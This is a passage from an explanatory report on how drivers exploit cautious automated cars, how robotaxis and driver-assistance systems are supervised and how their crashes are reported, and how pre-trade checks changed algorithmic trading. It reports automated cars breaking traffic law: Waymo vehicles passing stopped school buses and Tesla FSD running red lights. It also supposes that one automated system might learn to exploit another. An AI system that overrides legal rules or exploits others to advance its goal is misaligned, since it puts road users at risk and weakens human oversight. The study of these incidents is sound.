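The gap sizes in the two groups overlap a great deal. If you picked one cut-in from each group at random, the one in front of the Waymo would have the smaller gap about 57% of the time. Gaps of 5 to 10 metres made up 59% of cut-ins in front of the Waymo, compared with 37% in the other group. But the most dangerous gaps, those below 5 metres, were rarer in front of the Waymo, at 9% compared with 14%.

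Song's model correctly predicts the direction of this difference but overestimates its size. The median gap was about 2 metres shorter in front of a Waymo than in front of a human driver, whereas the model predicts a difference of 11 metres. More than half of the cut-ins in front of human drivers used gaps below 10 metres, although the driver in Song's model would have required 23. The study counted only cut-ins within 25 metres of the car behind, which lowers both medians, but many drivers clearly expect human drivers to make room too.

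Alhuraish and colleagues suggest two explanations for the smaller gaps in front of the Waymo. Drivers may knowingly exploit it, or they may feel safer in front of a car that brakes smoothly. The researchers think a difference in speed supports the first explanation. Cars cutting in front of the Waymo were travelling a median of 6.9 km/h faster than it, compared with 3.8 km/h for cars cutting in front of human drivers. The researchers describe this as drivers closing in faster and expecting the Waymo to accommodate them. But a car that is ahead and travelling faster is pulling away, so its driver can safely accept a smaller gap. The greater speed might therefore explain part of the smaller gap without any exploitation.

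The recordings also show which gaps drivers took but not which they refused. Waymo's cars tend to leave more space ahead of them, so drivers may have had different gaps to choose from. The dataset may also not be fully representative. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compared it with separate recordings of cars leaving a queue at a junction. Overall, human drivers behaved similarly in both. For one pairing of automated and human-driven cars, however, the following car in the separate recordings left about 2 seconds after the one in front, sooner than in any such case in Waymo's data.

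A comparison of two companies' cars gives better evidence that drivers take advantage of caution itself. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, studied cars from Waymo and Lyft at junctions where every approach has a stop sign and none has priority. As two cars approached, the researchers repeatedly estimated which would arrive first. If the car due to arrive second went through first, its driver had probably sped up or refused to slow down. Human drivers appeared to do this more often to Lyft's cars, which drove more cautiously, than to Waymo's, which drove more like people.

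Braking figures fit this pattern. When a human driver crossed first, the hardest braking the automated car needed averaged 0.39 metres per second squared for Waymo and 0.65 for Lyft. When both drivers were human, the averages for the one who crossed second were much closer, at 0.53 in Waymo's dataset and 0.61 in Lyft's. Lyft's cars drove more cautiously than people but still had to brake about as hard. But Lyft collected its data in Palo Alto, California, and Waymo in six cities, so local driving habits may account for some of the difference between the two companies' cars.

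Small field tests disagree about whether drivers adapt. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022), 18 drivers in the Netherlands encountered an ordinary car and one falsely presented as automated. They accepted smaller gaps in front of the supposedly automated car. In an exploratory British trial by TRL, a transport research company, a few participants felt more confident about pulling out in front of an automated car, but most judged the gap as they would with any other car. TRL noted that drivers had too little experience of automated cars to know to treat them differently, and that this could change.

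Several studies have found that people also follow automated cars more closely. This is weaker evidence of exploitation, because a driver gains little by following more closely. Drivers may do so because a car that changes speed smoothly is more comfortable to follow. Rahmani and colleagues also cite a critique that attributes the shorter distances to possible biases in data the automated cars recorded, and to differences among drivers and driving conditions.

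In theory, pedestrians have a stronger incentive than drivers to take advantage of a cautious car. Alhuraish and colleagues cite a 2018 argument by the planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball that if a car always yields, everyone around it does best by going first. On a busy street, one pedestrian after another could then hold up the same car. But the argument depends on people being sure the car will stop, and a pedestrian who is wrong about that has far more to lose than a driver.

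Crash records show who hit whom but give little information about why. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who reviewed Waymo's reports of its most serious crashes in 2025, found that in most of them another vehicle had hit a stationary Waymo or run into one from behind. An opportunistic driver could cause such a crash, but so could a distracted one, or one who didn't expect the Waymo to stop. Rahmani and colleagues point to crash reports from California in which unexpected behaviour by automated cars was a main factor. They also found that human drivers at stop-sign junctions had to brake harder behind an automated car than behind a human-driven one, so some of the friction around cautious cars comes from drivers being surprised by them.

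### Whether to label automated cars

A visible label should help if the main problem is surprise, because it would warn other drivers to expect cautious behaviour, but it could make exploitation worse by showing people which cars will yield. Volvo said in 2016 that it would leave its self-driving test cars in London unmarked so that other drivers wouldn't bully them. Mercedes-Benz, by contrast, later obtained permission in California and Nevada to fit turquoise lights that show when a car is driving itself.

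The American Trust game supports Volvo's concern, since the label alone cut cooperation by more than half. Karpus and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with repeated games in which algorithms could get people to cooperate, but only while the people believed they were playing with another human. Disguising machines carries a risk, however, because people who can't tell whether they are dealing with a machine might start treating other humans as badly as they treat machines.

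On the road, the effect of a label seems to depend on what drivers believe about automation. In a test with an automated Chevrolet Bolt, people followed more closely when the car was driving itself. It looked the same as when a human drove, so they must have been responding to how it moved. In a later experiment, only people who trusted the technology followed more closely when the car was made to look automated. Soni and colleagues likewise found that drivers came closer to a supposedly automated car after hearing positive information about how it behaved.

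A single label for every automated car would also be less informative to drivers than it seems. Waymo's and Lyft's cars behaved quite differently at the same kind of junction, so a driver who had learned what to expect from one could misjudge the other. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that some standardisation of behaviour might be useful for this reason.

Other drivers can already recognize most robotaxis by the sensors on the roof. Labels matter more for privately owned cars that can drive themselves but look ordinary. A light that came on only in automated mode would let other drivers tell when such a car was driving itself and perhaps wait for the mode in which it yields.

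### More assertive robotaxis

An operator can instead make its cars less willing to yield. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that Waymo had made its cars in San Francisco more assertive, after their passive driving had disrupted busy traffic. The comparison with Lyft suggests this could work, since drivers appeared to take advantage of Waymo's cars less often, even in the older recordings.

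Assertive driving can also mean driving closer to the limits of the rules. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. The next month, the federal road-safety regulator opened an investigation after a Waymo drove around a stopped school bus, and Waymo issued a software recall in December. The push for assertiveness may not have caused either incident, because a timid car can also misread a sign or a bus's flashing lights. But if operators make their cars less cautious because other drivers exploit them, other road users will bear some of the risk, including those who never took advantage of the cars' caution.

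Researchers disagree about what a car should do instead. Song proposes that automated cars keep gaps below 12 metres in busy merging areas, so that nobody has room to cut in, and occasionally refuse to let in a driver who tries. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend an extra buffer of at least 2 metres, because drivers cut in closer than the cars' designers may have assumed. A larger buffer makes each cut-in safer but may also invite more of them. Short gaps have a drawback too, because at 108 km/h, the free-flowing speed in Song's simulation, a car covers 12 metres in 0.4 seconds, which leaves almost no time to react if the car ahead brakes.

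### Cautious cars that smooth traffic

Restraint can also help everyone on the road. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2018), Stern and colleagues put more than 20 cars on a circular track in Arizona. With people driving, waves of braking appeared even though nothing was blocking the road. One driver slowed slightly, the next braked a little harder, and eventually cars further back had to stop. The researchers then controlled the speed of a single car so that it drove steadily instead of rushing to close the gap ahead. The waves shrank, and the cars used less fuel and braked less often.

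This result and Song's could both be right, though they seem to conflict. A few steady cars may improve traffic, while a much larger number may give drivers more opportunities to push in. The experiment's track had only one lane, so nobody could cut in, and about one car in 20 was controlled. At that share, m(1 − m) is about a fifth of its peak, so even Song's model would predict a small loss from exploitation.

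In November 2022, a research consortium called CIRCLES tested the idea on a real motorway with several lanes. It sent 100 cars with specially programmed cruise control into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. People steered while the software adjusted the speed. Early analyses suggested that traffic near the controlled cars used less fuel, so other drivers being able to change lanes didn't obviously cancel the benefit.

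However, these cars looked like ordinary ones and made up a small share of the traffic. Other drivers had little chance to learn which cars would leave them room, and Song's driver exploits only a car known to yield. The trial therefore shows that restrained driving can work among unrestrained drivers when the restrained cars are rare and hard to recognise. If such cars became common and easy to identify, other drivers could easily cut into the gaps they leave to absorb waves of braking.

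## What happens when automated vehicles with different human supervision share a road?

People supervise automated cars in different ways, and these cars meet each other on the road. In Austin and San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis share the streets with Teslas running Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, the version of FSD sold to car owners is a driver-assistance system. It steers, brakes and accelerates while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and stays ready to take over.

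Each regime is stricter in some ways. The Tesla has a live monitor who can overrule it at any moment if they are paying attention. The robotaxi has no such monitor, but its operator needs permits in some states and must report far more of its crashes.

### Who approves, watches, reports and pays

The United States does not require federal approval before a new car goes on the road. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, can check afterwards. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, based on its own certification. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification the same day.

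States can add their own requirements, and California's are among the best known. Germany, by contrast, requires advance approval for driverless cars. The table shows the main duties as of late 2026.

| | Robotaxi, United States | Driver assistance, United States | Driverless car, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The maker certifies the car. California also requires a permit for driverless operation and another to carry paying passengers. | The maker certifies the car. California requires no permit to use the system. | A federal agency approves the vehicle, and a state authority approves where it may drive. |
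| Watching | Remote staff answer the car's requests for help. | The person in the driver's seat watches continuously. | A qualified technical supervisor can switch the car off and release manoeuvres that it proposes. |
| Reporting | The maker or operator reports serious crashes within five days and many minor ones monthly. | The maker reports serious crashes within five days of hearing about them. The driver has no federal duty to report. | The car's keeper stores data on crashes and near misses, which the federal agency can demand. |
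| Paying | Claims fall mainly on the operator, which in California must show that it can cover $5 million. | Claims usually go to the driver's insurer first, but injured people can also sue the maker. | The keeper is liable even without fault and must carry insurance. |

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since June 2025, sets the American reporting duties. Under both regimes, companies named in the order must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a pedestrian or cyclist being hit. For driverless systems, they must also report crashes that left a vehicle needing a tow, and most crashes that cause more than $1,000 of damage. They must report crashes that cause less damage too if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle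 involved. A company that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

Police in San Bruno could not ticket a robotaxi because it had no driver. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to a robotaxi's operator. A person who commits a traffic violation while using driver assistance gets an ordinary ticket.

### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

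On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

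Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and can cross without help, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that they have made the safest choice. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion.

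This is approval delay under load, but the formula for the manager's queue of purchase requests assumes that requests arrive independently. In San Francisco, a single event caused many cars to request help at the same time. A remote team large enough for any ordinary Saturday could still have been far too small for that one. Driver assistance avoids this bottleneck because each car has its own supervisor, the driver.

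The delays also affected other people. A robotaxi that waits in a junction holds up everyone behind it, unlike a slow buyer in the purchasing example, who loses a deal. Some of the robotaxis blocked other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

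Waymo hasn't said how many requests its staff received or how long the cars waited, so we can't use the episode to test the formula. The queue may not have been the only cause. Waymo mentions only the backlog, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, and it warns about robotaxis losing contact with remote staff. Extra staff would shorten a queue but wouldn't help a car that can't reach them. Waymo also says that the failed signals were the main cause of the gridlock. This is plausible, since police had to direct traffic by hand, but Waymo has an interest in saying so.

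As the outage went on, Waymo paused its service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began sending the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Waymo said the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and that it was adapting them to the size of its fleet. It also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for firefighters, police and paramedics.

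Waymo therefore responded to the delay by reducing the need for approval, much as the manufacturer in the earlier example might. But it also gave the cars better information, which is safer than only removing a check. The update covers dark traffic signals and may not help much in the next event that confuses every car at once. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand some proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake.

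### Robotaxis passing school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until it is finished. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses but then drove on too early.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a feature meant to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove past to clear the road, putting a customary courtesy ahead of the legal requirement to wait. The report doesn't mention any attempt to make the cars more assertive towards drivers who bully them.

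Waymo found the first case through its own monitoring on 22 September and had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. An operator that owns its whole fleet can fix a fault in every car within weeks, though a single faulty software release can also affect them all.

The update didn't end the problem. Austin's school district, which films passing cars from its buses, had asked Waymo to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo declined and said its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 violations by late January, some of them after the recall.

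In one of the later cases, a human check made the outcome worse. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a preliminary account. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus coming the other way. Three cars overtook the bus. The Waymo sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car passed the bus while the Waymo waited for an answer. A remote worker in Michigan answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus, as did the car behind it.

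The Waymo would have obeyed the law if it had stayed where it was until the stop arm folded. The NTSB hasn't yet determined why the worker got the answer wrong. Automation bias or a poor camera view could explain the mistake. It is also unclear whether the car behind followed the Waymo's example or would have gone anyway. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles, so compliance was already poor on that street before the robotaxi moved.

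On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

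### Traffic violations under driver assistance

A supervisor in the driver's seat doesn't prevent violations either. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating nearly 2.9 million Teslas after reports that FSD had run red lights and made illegal manoeuvres. Accardi, in *3 Million Teslas Under Investigation For Dangerous Driving Using FSD*, counts 58 incidents at that stage, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. A later NHTSA letter raised the total to 80. Of these, 62 came from Tesla drivers' complaints, 14 from Tesla's own reports and four from the media, according to EVMagz.

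In each case, somebody was supposed to be watching and able to brake. Some drivers may have stopped paying attention, and others may have had too little time to react. The complaints can't show how often drivers stepped in successfully, because drivers who brake in time at a red light have little reason to complain to a regulator.

Driver assistance also lets the car's owner choose how aggressively the car drives. In October 2025, Tesla released a setting called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than its other settings, and NHTSA asked the company for information about it. Waymo, by contrast, sets the driving style of its whole fleet and is responsible for the result. A Tesla owner who picks the fastest setting arrives sooner, but other road users share the risk. The owner is still legally responsible, but this deters only owners who expect to be caught or to crash.

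Tesla now operates under both regimes, since it also runs robotaxis. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition alleging that these cars speed near schools. The petition relies on three links to video footage, and in October NHTSA had not decided whether to investigate further.

### Why crash reports can't show which regime is safer

Suppose a robotaxi fleet and a fleet of cars with driver-assistance systems are equally safe, and each has 60 crashes over the same distance. In each fleet, 20 crashes send someone to hospital or set off an airbag, 10 require a tow but nothing worse, and 30 result only in more than $1,000 of damage. The robotaxi operator has to report all 60, while the maker of the driver-assistance systems has to report only the 20 most serious. If the maker hears about half of those, it files 10 reports, and the robotaxis appear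 six times as dangerous.

Reporting duties also differ greatly. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will report about 5,425 crashes a year involving driverless-type systems (including those in trucks and test vehicles) and 3,704 involving driver assistance. Nearly half of the driverless-type crashes would be minor ones of a kind that makers of driver assistance never have to report.

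Companies also differ in what they learn about crashes involving their cars. When a Waymo hit a child near a school on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA (2026) the same day. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving its BlueCruise system from a social media post two weeks after it happened, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It learned of another, in Philadelphia, after a month, when federal investigators called. Ford collected data from its cars but had not designed the system to transmit crash information. The duty to report begins only when a company has notice of a crash, so a maker that collects less data has less to report. Consumer Reports wants the duty to cover any company that is technically able to monitor its cars.

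Raw counts can also make driver assistance look worse than it is, because millions of cars have it and there are only thousands of robotaxis. Dividing crashes by distance would correct for this, but NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* notes that companies don't have to disclose how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. In May 2026, the agency declined to add mileage to the reports. It said the order exists to give early warning of defects and isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

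Companies' own comparisons don't fill the gap. In a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators criticised the figures Tesla uses to promote FSD. Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was on within five seconds of the impact, whereas the federal order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes control ten seconds before a crash, it counts under the federal rule but not under Tesla's. The senators, who relied partly on a Reuters investigation, also said Tesla had compared its airbag crashes with a broader national category that includes many milder crashes.

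Even figures adjusted for distance would reflect differences in software, roads, weather and when drivers choose to switch assistance on, as well as differences in supervision. Tesla's two services might eventually allow a better comparison, since one company makes both. But Tesla regularly withholds details of its crashes as confidential business information. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found such redactions in the federal records of those crashes.

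The order's biggest gap, for the question of shared rules, is that it covers only crashes. Companies don't have to report a robotaxi that blocks a junction during a power cut unless it contributes to a collision, or one that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. The senators asked NHTSA to require reports of such incidents. The agency had already rejected near-miss reporting as too burdensome, but it plans to make the order a permanent regulation and may revisit its scope then.

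### Whether automated cars exploit one another

Neither these investigations nor the accounts of the power cut document one automated car exploiting or adapting to another. The robotaxis that trapped each other in San Francisco were all waiting, and none benefited.

Crash reports would be a poor place to find such behaviour, because a car that cuts in ahead of a robotaxi and makes it brake has caused no crash. If two automated cars from different companies collide, generally only one company has to report it, unless the other has different information. Waymo's recordings could reveal more, but a Tesla running FSD looks the same as one that a person is driving, so researchers would also need Tesla's data to tell them apart.

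Exploitation could still arise without anyone intending it. Waymo's school-bus fault shows that a car's decisions can depend on its predictions of what others will do. If a driver-assistance system learned that robotaxis reliably brake, it might pull into smaller gaps in front of them, as human drivers appear to do. Researchers could check for this by comparing the gaps the same system accepts in front of robotaxis with those it accepts in front of human drivers at similar speeds.

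## What happened when unchecked trading programs shared exchanges with checked ones?

Until 2011, some trading programs sent orders to stock exchanges without any checks, while others' orders had to pass a broker's checks first. That year, an American financial regulator made checks compulsory for all of them from a fixed date, so researchers could compare the same market before and after. Traffic studies that compare cautious cars with bold ones can't introduce supervision and measure what changes. Most of the trading programs followed fixed rules and were much simpler than today's AI agents, but they also acted for a principal without a person approving each order.

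An order is an instruction to buy or sell. A quote is a public offer to trade at a stated price, which anyone can accept until the trader who posted it changes or cancels it. Liquidity is the ease of trading quickly without moving the price much, and traders who post quotes provide it. A broker is a firm that trades on an exchange for clients, who usually aren't members of the exchange.

### Trading under a broker's name

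Each order on an American exchange carries the identifier of a broker, who is legally responsible for it. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rule *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) describes how clients used these identifiers. In the stricter arrangement, a client's orders passed through the broker's systems on their way to the exchange. Under sponsored access, they bypassed those systems. In the loosest form, called naked or unfiltered access, nothing checked the orders before they reached the exchange. The broker might not know what a client was trading in its name and could not stop it. Some brokers relied on clients' assurances that they had their own controls.

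Liability alone had therefore not led every broker to check. Clients could trade faster and more cheaply without checks, so a broker that insisted on them risked losing its fastest clients to one that didn't.

The SEC was especially worried about malfunctions. Some programs could place more than 1,000 orders a second. If one malfunctioned and kept sending orders for 300 shares at $20 a share, a two-minute delay in noticing would let through 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

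Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. The checks must be designed to block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit or that look like mistakes. For example, if a client with a limit of $10 million already has $9.9 million in orders, the checks should block an order for another $200,000. With few exceptions, the broker must control the checks itself. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Surveillance staff must also receive immediate reports of completed trades.

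The rule lets a program check orders, so a person doesn't have to approve each one. It mainly tightens the limits on authority and backs them with monitoring and liability. It applies on every exchange, to brokers' own trading as well as their clients'. The SEC expected these uniform standards to reduce opportunities for regulatory arbitrage, the practice of moving business to wherever the rules are loosest.

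### How a small delay made trading cheaper

A broker's check adds very little delay, but that delay can determine who reaches a quote first. Suppose a trader offers a share at $20.00, and news then makes it worth $20.10. The trader needs 300 microseconds (millionths of a second) to withdraw the offer. An unchecked program can accept it in 200 microseconds and gain 10 cents. If a check adds 150 microseconds, the program takes 350 and misses the offer.

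This is adverse selection through speed, and other investors pay for it. Suppose faster programs trade at the trader's outdated price in 5 of every 100 trades, each for one share. The trader loses 50 cents on those five and must earn about half a cent on each of the other 95 to break even. If the programs do this only twice, the trader needs to earn only about a fifth of a cent on each of the other 98. Competition then leads traders to offer better prices.

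Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, tested whether this happened by studying the rule's final provision, which took effect on 30 November 2011 and required brokers to check credit and capital limits before passing on orders. The checks delayed orders and drove some speed-dependent strategies out of the market. Traders who posted quotes were better able to update them when new information arrived. Adverse selection and trading costs fell.

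The *Internet Appendix to “Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity”* gives estimates of several effects for 120 American stocks, divided equally into large, medium and small, over the four months around the change. The table shows these estimates, adjusted for share prices, volatility and trading activity. Adverse selection here means how far the price had moved, 15 seconds after a trade, against the trader who posted the quote.

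| Stocks | Adverse selection per $10,000 traded | Share of trades that hit a new quote within 100–200 microseconds | Share that took more than 900 microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | down $0.70 | down 2.1 percentage points | up 2.5 percentage points |
| Large | down $0.20 | down 0.7 points | up 1.1 points |
| Medium | down $0.70 | down 3.1 points | up 3.5 points |
| Small | down $1.00 | down 2.9 points | up 3.3 points |

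Nasdaq quotes also adjusted faster to trades on other exchanges. The share of these updates that came within three milliseconds of the trade rose by 1.1 percentage points.

The researchers split the cost of a trade into two parts to see who benefited. Suppose you buy a share for $20.02 when the midpoint between the best buying and selling quotes is $20.00. You pay 2 cents above the midpoint. If the midpoint soon rises to $20.015, the seller loses 1.5 cents to the price movement and keeps half a cent. After the rule took effect, sellers like this one kept about the same amount but lost less to price movements. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the whole benefit went to the people who accept quotes. That suggests a saving of roughly 70 cents per $10,000 traded, or $70,000 per billion dollars.

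Year-end trading patterns don't explain the result, because the researchers found no similar effect around 30 November 2012. They also compared medium and small American stocks with similar-sized Canadian stocks that didn't trade in the United States. Liquidity improved in the American stocks relative to the Canadian ones, while quoting and trading activity fell. This comparison used cruder daily data and left out the largest companies. Public trading data also don't identify who sent each order, so the researchers inferred from changes in the order flow that fast traders had left.

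The gain came from the delay the checks caused rather than from what they looked for, so an equal delay with no check might have lowered costs just as much. The delay also had to fall on the programs that had been exploiting other traders' out-of-date quotes. When only the careful side has to wait, as with the manufacturer's agent, a delay raises costs.

### Fast brokers and slow clients

Some traders objected that the rule would only change who was fastest. Adam Afshar, the head of an automated trading firm, argued in Markets Media's *Market Access Rule Debated* that it could create a two-tier market in which brokers trade faster than their clients.

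Brokers have to check their own orders too, so the rule doesn't openly favour them. But a broker can build the checks into its own trading system, while a client has to send orders through someone else's. A client could avoid this by registering as a broker, but it would then take on a broker's duties.

Lower average costs don't refute Afshar's objection, because the averages combine very different investors. A long-term investor gains from better quotes and hardly notices a delay of microseconds, but a client whose strategy depends on being first may lose to a broker using the same strategy. That loss matters less if the client mostly used its speed to accept quotes before their owners could update them, because its loss is then part of how everyone else gained.

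### Knight Capital's failed checks

Eight months after the last provision took effect, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its own checks didn't work. The SEC (2013) traced the problem to a function that Knight no longer used but had left in its order router. Knight had broken this function in 2005 when it moved some code. In late July 2012, Knight installed new software incorrectly, and certain customer orders began to trigger the old function.

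The router could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. In the first 45 minutes of trading on 1 August, it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. That is about 1,500 orders a second, faster than the runaway program in the SEC's example. According to the SEC's order, as quoted by Courthouse News, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks that it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others.

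Knight had risk controls, but none compared the orders leaving the router with the customer orders going in. Its financial controls couldn't block orders that took the whole firm past its capital limit, and the account that received the unwanted shares had no link to the automated controls on the firm's total exposure. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them that day.

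The annual review missed this because it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It paid too little attention to what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight looked like a tightly supervised firm on paper, and other traders had no way of knowing otherwise when its orders arrived. An agent's official oversight regime can be a poor guide to how well anyone controls it.

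Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of its loss. The prospect of the loss should have been a far stronger reason to test the router, so heavier fines might not have helped much, though testing might have. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers under the SEC, now gives more specific advice in its *Market Access Rule*. It suggests that firms test whether their automatic blocks trigger when they should, and whether the limits would stop, say, a very large order in a share that few people trade.

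Lawyers who advise such firms have complained that regulators explain the rule mainly by punishing people for breaking it. Bashur and Eckert (2021) report in *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity* that firms paid about $80 million in fines in the rule's first decade, about a sixth of what Knight lost in one morning.

### Unequal pauses on 6 May 2010

Shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) also trade on other exchanges and private venues. In 2010, the NYSE had its own safeguard against sudden price movements, called liquidity replenishment points. When a share's price moved too far, the NYSE slowed trading in it and paused to let more buyers and sellers arrive, but other venues could keep trading it.

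This kind of pause could make a price fall worse. Suppose the NYSE has buyers for 8,000 shares at about $40, and other venues have buyers for 2,000 at about the same price. The only other bid on those venues is a stub quote, a one-cent bid that a trader posts to meet a duty to quote and never expects anyone to accept. Someone then places an order to sell 3,000 shares at whatever price is available. If the NYSE is open, all 3,000 sell for about $40. If it has paused and the order goes to the other venues, the last 1,000 sell for one cent each.

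On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell more than 5% in a few minutes and then recovered, in what is now known as the flash crash. Twelve days later, staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators, published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). About 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 p.m. price, but others fell much further, some to a single cent. The staff reported two opposing theories about the NYSE's pauses. The pauses may have sent orders to other venues and pushed prices down there, as in the example, or they may have attracted enough buyers to absorb some of the selling.

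The staff also considered a rule called self-help, which lets an exchange stop sending orders to another exchange that repeatedly fails to respond within a second. Two exchanges had used it against NYSE Arca, the NYSE's sister exchange, shortly before 2:40, which might have cut other traders off from the buyers there.

### What traders told the investigators

The investigators interviewed traders throughout the summer and found little support for either concern. Berman (2010), an SEC official, recalls in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that the investigators had expected to hear a great deal about the NYSE's pauses and self-help. Traders who had withdrawn their quotes said the pauses hadn't stopped them from trading, although seeing so many worried them. Self-help generally caused them no trouble because they had their own connections to each exchange.

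The trading firms' own safeguards were a bigger problem. Prices moved so fast that many firms reached their limits on positions, risk or losses, or began to suspect that their data was wrong. *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011), by the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee on Emerging Regulatory Issues, adds that many trading programs shut down until senior staff could review and restart them. Each firm may have been acting prudently, but together they removed buyers from the market when sellers most needed them.

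Few buyers were left for shares such as Procter & Gamble's. The price had already fallen 23%, and in the next minute it reached a low 36% below its earlier level while almost 500,000 shares changed hands. It rose more than 25% in the following five minutes. Berman wondered why nobody in the market had put up $25 million to buy those shares at the 23% discount.

Meanwhile, a large investor's program kept selling E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. It had started at 2:32 with an order to sell 75,000 contracts and no restriction on price or time. Buyers had been offering to take about 100,000 contracts that morning, but only about 1,000 by about 2:45. Other traders' reactions to the order spread over several minutes, first through futures and then through shares.

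This resembles a loosely supervised agent continuing while supervised ones stop to ask for help, but the comparison is imperfect because a program without a price limit may still have somebody watching it. The investigators also relied partly on firms' explanations of their own conduct, and a firm that left the market has an obvious reason to describe leaving as prudent. Those firms had direct connections to every exchange, while an ordinary investor's order went wherever a broker's system sent it, so the NYSE's pauses could still have harmed people whom the interviews didn't cover.

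A different pause seems to have worked. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds at 2:45:28, and the price then rebounded, even though the large investor still had about half its contracts to sell. The E-mini trades only on that exchange, so nobody could sell it elsewhere during the pause. The advisory committee gave the exchange credit but doubted that five seconds would be enough if prices were falling because of real news.

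### From separate pauses to common limits

In the crash, trading firms' own pauses started at different times and worked in different ways. Berman compared this to a sports stadium, where everyone can see the field if they all sit or all stand, but the result is a mess if only half of them stand.

The SEC, the exchanges and FINRA responded in June 2010 with a trial rule that required every American market to stop trading a share for at least five minutes if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. They started with the S&P 500 and in September extended the trial to the roughly 1,000 companies in the Russell 1000 index and some exchange-traded funds.

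The common pause prevented sellers from moving to another exchange, but a single mistaken trade could trigger it. The pause didn't cancel that trade, which might have happened at an absurd price, and it kept the market closed even if buyers returned after a few seconds.

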